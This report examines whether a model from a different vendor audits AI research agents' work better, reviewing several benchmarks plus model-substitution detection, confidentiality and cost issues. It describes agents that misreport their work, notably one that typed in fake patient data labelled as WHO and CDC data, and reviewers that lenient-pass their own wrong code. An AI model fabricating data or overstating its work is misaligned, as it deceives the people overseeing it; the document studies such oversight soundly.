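| Other explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| A second look | The producer's own model audits the work in a fresh session |
| A stronger auditor | An equally capable model from the producer's vendor audits the work |
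| Extra computation | The producer gets the same extra budget to check its own work |
| A new prompt | Every auditor gets the same instructions, files and tools |

The second comparison is the hardest to arrange, because no two models are equally capable at everything. A crossed experiment does not require perfectly matched models.

### The crossed experiment

Take two models from different vendors, A and B. Each does some research, and each then audits both its own work and the other's under the same conditions. Let $d_{BA}$ be the share of A's errors that B detects, and define the other three rates in the same way, with the auditor first. The vendor effect is

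$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{BA} + d_{AB} - d_{AA} - d_{BB})$$

The table gives two possible sets of results.

| | A's errors, case 1 | B's errors, case 1 | A's errors, case 2 | B's errors, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by A | 60% | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| Detected by B | 70% | 62% | 70% | 70% |

In case 1, each model audits the other's work better than its own, and the vendor effect is half of 70 + 72 − 60 − 62, or 10 percentage points. In case 2, B detects 70% of the errors and A detects 60%, no matter who made them. B is the better auditor, but the vendor effect is half of 70 + 60 − 60 − 70, or zero.

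In both cases, a laboratory that used only A as its producer would see the detection rate rise from 60% to 70% when it replaced A with B as the auditor, and it might credit the change of vendor. To separate the two explanations, the laboratory would also need to have both models audit B's work.

The formula works because skill and difficulty cancel. Suppose each detection rate is the sum of a common baseline $m$, the auditor's skill $s$, the ease $e$ of spotting that producer's errors, and a bonus $v$ when the two models come from different vendors. The two cross-vendor rates then add up to $2m + s_A + s_B + e_A + e_B + 2v$. The other two add up to the same amount without the $2v$. A one-way test measures something else:

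$$d_{BA} - d_{AA} = v + s_B - s_A$$

The sum is only an approximation. For example, an auditor that already detects 98% of errors cannot gain a ten-point bonus, so the experiment works best with errors that are neither very easy nor almost impossible to detect.

The detection rate alone can also mislead, because if both models are merely harsher on each other's work, they will detect more errors and block more sound increments. Applying the same formula to the false-block rates gives the effect on false blocks, and subtracting this from the effect on detection gives the effect on Youden's J.

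With only one model per vendor, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of changing vendors from the effect of changing models. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 detects 60% of its own errors, another Claude model of equal skill detects 68% of them, and a comparable GPT model detects 70%. Eight points of the improvement then come from using a different model, and only two from using a different vendor. With two models from each vendor, a researcher could compare the average detection rate in the eight cross-vendor audits with that in the four audits between models from the same vendor. Each model makes up the same share of the auditors and of the audited models in both groups, so differences in skill and difficulty again cancel.

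The experiment would need about 175 independent errors from each producer to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. With 40 from each, the estimate in case 1 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, too wide to distinguish a ten-point effect from none. The experiment needs somewhat fewer errors if the two auditors tend to find the same ones, and more if many errors come from the same increment.

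### Code

BOBA-Bench comes closest to this design, because all ten of its models reviewed code by all ten. With more than two models, the formula becomes an average over the reviewers of the share of its own wrong code that each one accepts, minus the share it accepts of the other nine models' wrong code. Every model has equal weight as an author and as a reviewer on both sides of the subtraction, so the average measures the effect of changing the model with skill and difficulty removed.

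On finished code, a model accepts more of its own mistakes than of other models' mistakes, and a difference in ability cannot explain this. Data published by Cuadron and Gupta give an estimated average gap of 10 to 15 points across all ten models. The GPT reviewers raise that average, since each has a gap of 30 points or more.

Much of that gain has little value, though, because the GPT reviewers were also stricter with other models' correct code. Their J was at most 0.09 higher on other models' code than on their own, and possibly no higher.

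The results for Claude Opus 5.5 look more promising. It caught 9% of its own wrong code and 25% of the other models'. It rejected only 7.8% of correct code overall, so its false-block rate on other models' code was at most 8.7%, and its J was at least six points higher on their code than on its own. But Opus 5.5 was also the strongest producer in the benchmark, so its mistakes may have been harder for any reviewer to catch. Ruling that out would require checking how often the other nine reviewers caught the same mistakes.

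The published averages don't show whether changing the vendor helps, because they pool all the other models whose code each reviewer checks. Suppose a GPT reviewer accepts 75% of its own wrong code and an average of 45% of the wrong code by nine other models, two of which are also GPT models. It could be accepting 45% from both the GPT models and the other seven, in which case the vendor makes no difference. Or it could be accepting 75% from the two GPT models and about 36% from the other seven, in which case the vendor makes a difference of 39 points.

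Cuadron and Gupta show the results for each pairing of author and reviewer only in a chart, but they have released the records of every run and their analysis scripts, so anyone could separate the two GPT models from the rest. The data cover four Claude models, three GPT models and two GLM models, which would allow the comparison between vendors described above. This is the only experiment considered here that could show the effect of changing vendor without new audits.

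#### Two reviews from one vendor or from two

For a laboratory with a fixed budget, the more practical choice is between a second review by the same model and one by a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, tested this on ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30 items. The same Claude model, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models each reviewed every item three times under each condition.

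A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better or worse than one by Claude in a fresh session. But one Claude review and one by another vendor's model together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%.

Song also compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, a comparison that product announcements tend to lack. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors. It may therefore have outperformed two Claude reviews because the models had different blind spots, or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer of these artifacts. Claude wrote all the artifacts, so the experiment covers only half of the crossed design and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

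Changing the vendor was not sufficient by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. The Claude results are also somewhat uncertain, because the original outputs of those sessions no longer exist. Claude Code had transcribed them into structured files, and Song excluded one run whose findings appeared almost word for word in the script that wrote the files.

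In Song's measure of overlap, two reviews of the same artifact by the same model shared 52% of the planted errors that either had found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A second vendor's model therefore finds many errors that the first reviewer missed, but so does a second review by the first model. The benefit of changing the model is the difference between the two. The common argument for second vendors based on "new" findings therefore greatly overstates that benefit.

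*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes how easily such a list arises. OpenAI's Codex and a Claude Opus model reviewed the same commit with the same prompt, and each reported problems that the other had not. The paper warns against calling this a family effect. Only Claude could run the code, and it used 251,000 tokens to Codex's 129,000. Each model also ran only once, so it is unclear how many of the ten unmatched findings came from the change of family and how many from ordinary variation between runs.

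#### GitHub's Rubber Duck

The best-known commercial result has the same weakness. In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, which reviews the work of its Copilot command-line agent using a model from a different family. If Claude is writing the code, Copilot can use GPT-5.4 to criticise the plan, a complicated change or a set of tests. The reviewer lists possible problems, and the Claude agent decides what to do about them.

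GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from real software projects. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more expensive model. GitHub reports that the reviewer helps most on hard problems, which involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on these problems, and 4.8% higher on the hardest ones.

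The first percentage sounds much larger than the others because it is a share of the gap between Sonnet and Opus. If the gain was 3.8 points on hard problems and smaller elsewhere, the average gain was below 3.8 points and the whole gap was about five points or less. Catching up with a larger model may still be worth the price of the reviews, but here it means solving a few more problems in every hundred.

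GitHub compares three arrangements: Sonnet alone, Opus alone, and Sonnet with GPT-5.4. At least four others would be necessary to attribute the gain to the second vendor:

- Sonnet with a second Sonnet as its reviewer
- Sonnet with Opus as its reviewer
- Sonnet alone with the extra computation that the reviews used
- GPT-5.4 as the producer, with both a GPT and a Claude reviewer

The main difficulty is that GPT-5.4 may simply be a better programmer than Sonnet, in which case its criticism would improve the code partly for that reason. Opus, which has the same developer as Sonnet, might have helped as much or more. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* says that a different model is less likely to share the blind spots of the one that wrote the code, and acknowledges that the review adds a further reasoning pass and extra model usage. The published comparison does not separate the effect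 of using a different model from the effect of this additional work.

GitHub's examples don't show whether changing vendor helps either. In one, the reviewer noticed a loop that overwrote the same entry on each iteration, silently dropping three of the four categories of search filter. The fault was serious, but nothing about it suggests that a fresh Claude session would have missed it.

GitHub later added Claude as a reviewer for GPT sessions and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. It promised the same benefits for GPT sessions but gave no new measurements in the announcement. Since the product now has reviews in both directions between the two vendors, GitHub would only need to add same-vendor reviewers to run a crossed experiment.

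Cuadron and Gupta cite a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, some because their instructions were incomplete or misleading. This doesn't necessarily favour any of GitHub's three arrangements, since all were tested on the same tasks. But a gain of a few percentage points is small compared with the share of tasks that may be faulty, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison on the sound ones.

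Together, the code experiments support having a different model review the work, at least when the model that produced it reviews its own work too leniently. They don't yet show that the reviewer has to come from a different company.

### Written reports

Critique, a feature of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is closer to research because it works on reports that the agent has compiled from web and workplace sources. Microsoft says a GPT model writes the report, and Claude then strengthens its structure, fills gaps and checks that citations support the main statements.

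*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports a headline improvement of 13.88% over Perplexity Deep Research on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. Perplexity Deep Research is a rival product, so the figure does not measure the gain from adding Claude to GPT. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Researcher scored 7.0 points higher, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50.

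The difference is too large to be chance, since the standard error was 1.9 points. But the products differ in their search tools, prompts, software and main model, as well as in whether a second vendor reviews the draft, so Researcher might have beaten Perplexity even without Critique. Microsoft also measured only its own system and took Perplexity's score from the original paper, so the scores are comparable only if both groups tested and graded their systems in the same way.

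A language model probably did the grading, but Microsoft doesn't name it in the caption to its results. If it wasn't the grader used in the original paper, the scores might not be comparable. Self-preference could also have affected the scores if the grader was a Claude or GPT model, since both had worked on the winning report.

The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher* reports that Critique also scored higher than "the single-model approach" in all ten fields, which is a more relevant comparison. If that phrase means Researcher without the second pass, the result is evidence that reviewing a draft improves it. It doesn't show whether Claude reviews GPT's draft better than another GPT model would, because none of these figures comes from a GPT draft that a second GPT model reviewed with the same instructions.

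The kind of improvement also matters for an audit. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* reports gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Most of the benefit on these measures is what one would expect from a good editor. An auditor is supposed to find claims that the evidence doesn't support, and a report can become broader and better organised while keeping every false claim.

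Song's experiment has the only same-model comparison here that includes written material. The models from other vendors did better on the documents, where the best of them reached an F1 of 42.1%, while the fresh Claude session did better on the code, with an F1 of 40.7%. A second vendor may help more with prose than with programs, but with only ten artifacts in each group and one producer, the difference could as easily reflect the particular strengths of Gemini and GPT-5.4. The evidence supports giving written reports a second pass, but provides little basis for choosing whose model should do it.

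### Research

The auditor in *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) checked software setups rather than scientific papers, but its task was much like a research auditor's. One agent had to install a piece of software, fill it with realistic data and produce screenshots and logs to show that everything worked. The auditor then compared these records and the underlying scripts with a checklist. Like a research agent, the first agent often claimed more than it had done, for instance by using placeholder data instead of finding real data.

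Aggarwal and colleagues had ten applications audited both by the model that had done the work and by a different model. Both auditors found all the critical problems. The different model found an average of 2.1 more problems per application, mostly of low or moderate severity.

One of these extra problems would be serious in a study. The agent had set up OpenELIS, a laboratory records system, with patient data that a code comment attributed to the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. The self-audit accepted the data as realistic. The other model opened the script that loaded the data and found that the agent had typed in the values itself. The comment misled only the auditor that shared the agent's weights, as supporters of cross-vendor auditing would predict.

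The result is hard to interpret beyond that example. In the main comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues call the second auditor only "a different model", so it could have come from the same vendor. They do not report the reverse test, with the first model auditing the second's work. They also do not report a false-alarm rate, and a stricter auditor would also raise more minor objections. Both auditors caught every critical problem, so an operator who blocks work only for critical problems would have reached the same verdicts with either one.

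Tanveer (2026) did count false alarms in a small mathematics study, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the criticism and could revise once. The J values below are calculated from Tanveer's counts.

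| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 0.51 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 0.54 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 0.04 | 52% |

The outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, and Gemini had almost the same J, so they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differed in how readily they objected. gpt-oss-20b produced the highest final accuracy and made only one false rejection, while Gemini was harsh on its own work. The GPT models in BOBA-Bench were lenient with theirs, so a laboratory cannot assume that a model will go easy on itself.

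Gemini's harsh reviews of its own answers did little damage because it did not act on most of them. It rejected 18 correct answers but changed three when asked to revise, and all three became wrong. Tanveer calculates that if Gemini had acted on every objection, its accuracy would have fallen below the 52% it achieved with no review.

The six-point difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers is not statistically significant (p = 0.238), as Tanveer acknowledges. The budgets were also unequal, with the outside review using about 2,840 extra tokens per problem and the other review about 1,540. About 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which would have lowered both of its rejection rates. As a reviewer, Llama, which is from a different vendor but can't do the work, changed none of the 100 final answers and roughly doubled the total number of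 tokens.

The case for a vendor effect in research rests on analogies with code, software configuration and mathematics. None of the comparisons in those fields had agents from two vendors audit each other's studies, with known errors and a count of false blocks. A second vendor plausibly helps when the fault lies in how the producer's model habitually reads or writes something, as in the OpenELIS example. For other faults, such as an error in a handbook given to both models, what the auditor reads may matter more than which vendor made it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment with a fixed number of model calls in which groups of different models that all read the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals. With independent sources of evidence, the approval rate was 22.9%.

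A laboratory can choose an auditor without knowing whether a change of vendor itself helps. It can test candidates on its own past work, including a fresh session of the model that produced the work and another model from the same vendor. The auditor with the best error rates for the money is the right choice, whether those rates result from its vendor or its skill.

The reason for B's ten-point advantage in auditing A's work matters when the models change. In case 2 above, the advantage would disappear as soon as A's vendor released a model as skilled as B. In case 1, A and B are equally skilled overall, so a new model from A's vendor would have to improve on A by enough to make up the ten points. Vendors release new models every few months, and a laboratory that has tested only one direction would have to repeat the test each time to find out which case it was in.

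## What it takes to send research to a second company's model

A laboratory that has found a good auditor still has to use it through another company's service. That company, or a reseller in between, receives a copy of everything the laboratory submits and decides which model answers. It can also refuse a request, retire the model or close the account.

### Which model answered?

Dong and Chen concede that CrossAudit's records prove an exchange took place, but not which model wrote the reply. An operator can fill in the configuration file honestly and still be wrong, because the provider may have switched models without telling anyone.

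*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this *model substitution*. A provider may do it to save money or because the advertised model is overloaded. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the advertised one, or another company's model. Any of these could make the audit worse, but only another company's model can turn a cross-vendor audit into a same-vendor one.

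Unofficial resellers pose the clearest risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5, often in places where the vendors do not sell it. Code from 187 research papers used them. The researchers compared answers from 24 model offerings across three of these services with those of known models, and 11 failed this identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

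Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it. They also chose popular services instead of a random sample, and excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so the failure rate doesn't apply to those channels. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites one apparent swap from this research, in which the much smaller GLM-4-9B replaced GPT-5. If a laboratory using GLM to produce its research had bought GPT-5 audits from that service, a GLM model would have audited the work of another GLM model, even though two different vendors were listed on the receipts.

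Asking the auditor for its name does little to confirm which model it is. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a hidden instruction that they were Meta's Llama, the models generally identified themselves as Llama.

Statistical tests are more reliable. The one that Wang and colleagues propose relies on models' habits in choosing tools. A model that can send a message through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, with no reason to prefer any of them, will still favour one, and different models have different favourites. The tester presents 20 such choices 50 times each, both to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model. If $\varphi^S$ and $\varphi^R$ are the lists of how often each chose every option, the difference between them is

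$$T = \lVert \varphi^R - \varphi^S \rVert^2$$

The tester then shuffles the answers between the two sources 1,000 times and recalculates $T$ each time. If the original $T$ exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the models differ.

The table compares this test with two older ones that analyse the wording of answers. The last column covers honest providers that add their own hidden instructions to each request, as many do.

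| Test | Pairs of different models told apart (of 630) | False alarms on identical models (of 36) | False alarms with added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (MET) | 630 | 0 | 67% |
| Rank-based test (RUT) | 630 | 2 | 53% |
| AgentProv | 630 | 0 | 7% |

All three tests caught every complete substitution. The older tests do badly in the last column because added instructions change a model's wording more than its choice of tools. The 36 models were small, but the new test also distinguished nine closed OpenAI models from one another. Testing those models required OpenAI's official service as the trusted reference, so the test can detect a dishonest reseller but not a vendor that quietly changes its own model.

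A provider could also switch models on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this, which runs the claimed model on the tester's own computer and measures how surprising it finds each answer. For an answer made of word fragments $t = 1, \dots, L$, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at fragment $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the expected surprise under the model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. An honest provider's settings can make every answer somewhat more surprising, so the test first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

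With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the six settings where the substitute came from another model family, the test detected it at least 99% of the time, which is reassuring because this is the kind of substitution that could defeat a cross-vendor audit. But in one setting the test never detected an older Qwen release substituted for the current one, even with 400 requests.

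This test requires the claimed model's weights, so it cannot check Claude or the closed GPT models. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Passing a test therefore doesn't establish which model wrote a particular audit.

Dong and Chen suggest vendor-signed replies and attested inference as remedies. If OpenAI signed its replies, the laboratory could confirm that a reply came from OpenAI and that no reseller had altered it, but would still have to trust OpenAI about which of its models wrote it. In attested inference, the model runs in a protected part of the hardware, which signs a hash of the software and weights it has loaded. If the vendor published the expected hash, the laboratory could confirm that the same model had performed every audit.

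Neither remedy would reveal a model's lineage, so an auditor distilled from the producer would pass both checks. Attestation also depends on providers adopting suitable hardware. Until they do, a laboratory's best protection is to buy from the vendor directly or through a documented channel, and to record which one it used.

### Unpublished work leaves the building

Every audit sends the increment to a second company, which is not bound by the promises the producer's vendor made about storing the laboratory's data or training on it. Dong and Chen note that the material may be unpublished or patentable, and leave the terms to each laboratory. A laboratory that plans to apply for a patent should agree confidentiality terms before the first audit, because disclosure without them could jeopardise the application.

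Critique, the feature in which Claude reviews a GPT report, shows how a large organisation can control whether its research goes to a second company's model. Microsoft says an administrator must allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use Critique. Its instructions direct administrators to information about Anthropic's role as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. The customer can therefore deal with one supplier instead of two, but relies on Microsoft to say which model did the review.

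ARIS, the open-source research system, lets its users decide whether to send their research to another company's model. Yang and colleagues warn that a reviewer with access to the whole repository may send source code to outside services. They advise against giving the reviewer this access to sensitive code or secrets without an approved way to run it locally. Version 0.4 had no such option, but they planned to add one.

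Sending less material is not a good solution, because the auditor in the DiscoveryAgent experiment missed most of the false claims when it had only the report. A laboratory can safely remove passwords, and often patients' names, but not the measurements that the auditor is supposed to check. CrossAudit's public copy of the chemistry audits hides the scientific values and keeps the rule citations, so outsiders can follow the process, but an auditor would have little to verify.

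The choice of provider also affects confidentiality. Of the 17 shadow APIs, 15 were run by individuals whose identity Zhang and colleagues could not verify. A laboratory that used one to save money would be giving unpublished research to a stranger, and would have little chance of enforcing any promise to keep it confidential.

### Rival vendors can withdraw access

Cross-vendor auditing makes a laboratory depend on two companies that usually compete. A dispute between them, or between one of them and a reseller, can interrupt the audits even if the laboratory has done nothing wrong.

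Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several vendors, came close to such an interruption in 2026. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would provide no future models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave 76 days' notice, the maximum the contract provided.

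The cutoff never happened, and on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, which Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes as having stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, also gained access to the newer GPT-6 models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic notes that little is known about the protections.

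A laboratory that ran its auditor through Cursor would have gone about three months without knowing whether it needed a replacement. It could have reduced that risk by having its own OpenAI account. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that the planned cutoff covered the models Cursor supplied, while developers could have kept using supported models with their own API keys.

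A direct account gives less protection to a laboratory that develops AI models itself. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had violated its terms, which barred customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. It also said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception covers OpenAI's tests of Claude, but not necessarily the use of Claude to audit OpenAI's own research.

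Restrictions of this kind are not unique to Anthropic. In its announcement about Cursor, OpenAI describes xAI's distillation of its models as a breach of its terms, and adds that xAI's own terms are similar. Whether a restriction on developing competing models covers an audit probably depends on what the laboratory does with the findings:

- *Correcting a chemistry report.* This does not develop an AI model, so the restriction should not apply.
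- *Correcting a study of how to train AI models.* The auditor's advice could improve a method that later produces a competitor. A university studying an old public model has less to worry about than a company preparing a product.
- *Training the producer on the audit findings.* This comes closest to what the restriction is meant to prevent, because one vendor's outputs would shape a model that may compete with it.

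The last use is plausible, since Dong and Chen describe audit records as possible training material for better producers and auditors. They worry that a model trained this way would learn to satisfy the rulebook, but a laboratory would also need to check the auditor's terms of use. Because such terms vary and change, a laboratory that studies AI should get the vendor's written permission for its audits.

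Losing access to the auditor model is especially disruptive under CrossAudit because the producer cannot add another increment to the record without a valid audit. The laboratory should test a backup auditor in advance, preferably from a third vendor.

### Refusals and retired versions

Vendors train their models to refuse some requests about biology and computer security, and an audit in those fields can resemble such a request. The producer's vendor may have approved a project that the auditor's vendor has never heard of. Suppose a research agent is developing a test for a dangerous virus, and the increment contains parts of the virus's genetic sequence. The auditor might refuse to read the increment, even though it only has to check the statistics.

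CrossAudit would send a bare refusal to a person, because such a refusal cites no rules. A partial refusal is harder to notice. The auditor might check the statistics, silently skip the sequence and return a report that looks complete. Requiring the auditor to list every file it examined and every check it declined to make would help show what it skipped.

It is unclear how often refusals interrupt research audits. A laboratory can find out for its own field by giving each candidate auditor some past increments, including the most sensitive ones it is allowed to share. If refusals are common, people will have to audit much of the work themselves, and this will tend to be the work where mistakes could be most dangerous. Switching to a reseller would not solve the problem, because the laboratory could not predict what that auditor would refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores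 for models on shadow APIs ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's score to nearly double it.

Even an auditor that accepts all the work may later become unavailable, because vendors regularly replace their models and eventually withdraw the old ones. The auditor model changed several times during CrossAudit's chemistry deployment. Recording which model performed each audit makes such changes visible, but does not make results from different auditors comparable.

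If both auditors reviewed the same increments before the switch, their block rates would be easier to compare. Suppose the old auditor blocks 12 of 60 past increments and the new one blocks 21. If the share of new work blocked then rises from 20% to 35%, the change of auditor is enough to explain the rise, without any decline in the research. The comparison has to happen while the old model is still available, so the laboratory should save a suitable set of increments before the vendor announces that model's retirement.

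An auditor with public weights avoids many of these problems. The laboratory can run it on its own computers, which keeps unpublished work in-house, and can use the same version for years because no vendor can close the account or substitute another model. But the laboratory has to pay for the hardware, and the best open model may be a worse auditor than a closed one. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b reviewed mathematical answers well in Tanveer's study, but checking a final number is much easier than auditing a repository.

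### What an audit costs

Few measured prices for audits exist. Dong and Chen give no price because they did not record the tokens used in each cycle. They expect the cost of a call to depend on how much the auditor reads, not on how much computation the experiment used. Auditing a short results file from a week-long simulation should therefore cost little compared with the simulation. An auditor that can open files and run commands reads more and so costs more, and each round of revision adds another audit.

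ARIS lets users choose among four effort levels. The lowest is about 0.4 times the standard level, and the highest is five to eight times. The level changes the number of papers, ideas and review rounds, but every review through OpenAI's Codex uses the same very high reasoning setting. Choosing the lowest level therefore saves money mainly by reducing the number of reviews.

Checking the auditor's identity is cheap where it is possible. A 200-request test with *API-TAIL* costs less than 16 US cents in API charges and uses two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

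People's time is likely to cost far more than the model calls. If an increment needs $r$ audit rounds on average at a price of $c$ each, and a share $e$ of increments goes to a person whose time costs $h$ per case, the average cost per increment is

$$C = rc + eh$$

In an example with invented but plausible figures, each increment takes two rounds of model calls at $0.50 each, and each increment escalated to a person also takes half an hour of their time at $60 an hour. If one increment in ten is escalated, the average cost per increment is $4, of which $3 is human time. If every increment is escalated, as would happen with an auditor that blocks everything, the cost is $31. In the first case, free model calls would save only a quarter of the total, while halving the number of escalations would save more than a third.

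Human time is also the requirement we know least about. No one recorded it during the chemistry deployment, and Dong and Chen describe the saving they hope for as a hypothesis they have not yet measured. A laboratory could start by recording when someone opens and closes each case, and how often that person overrules the auditor.
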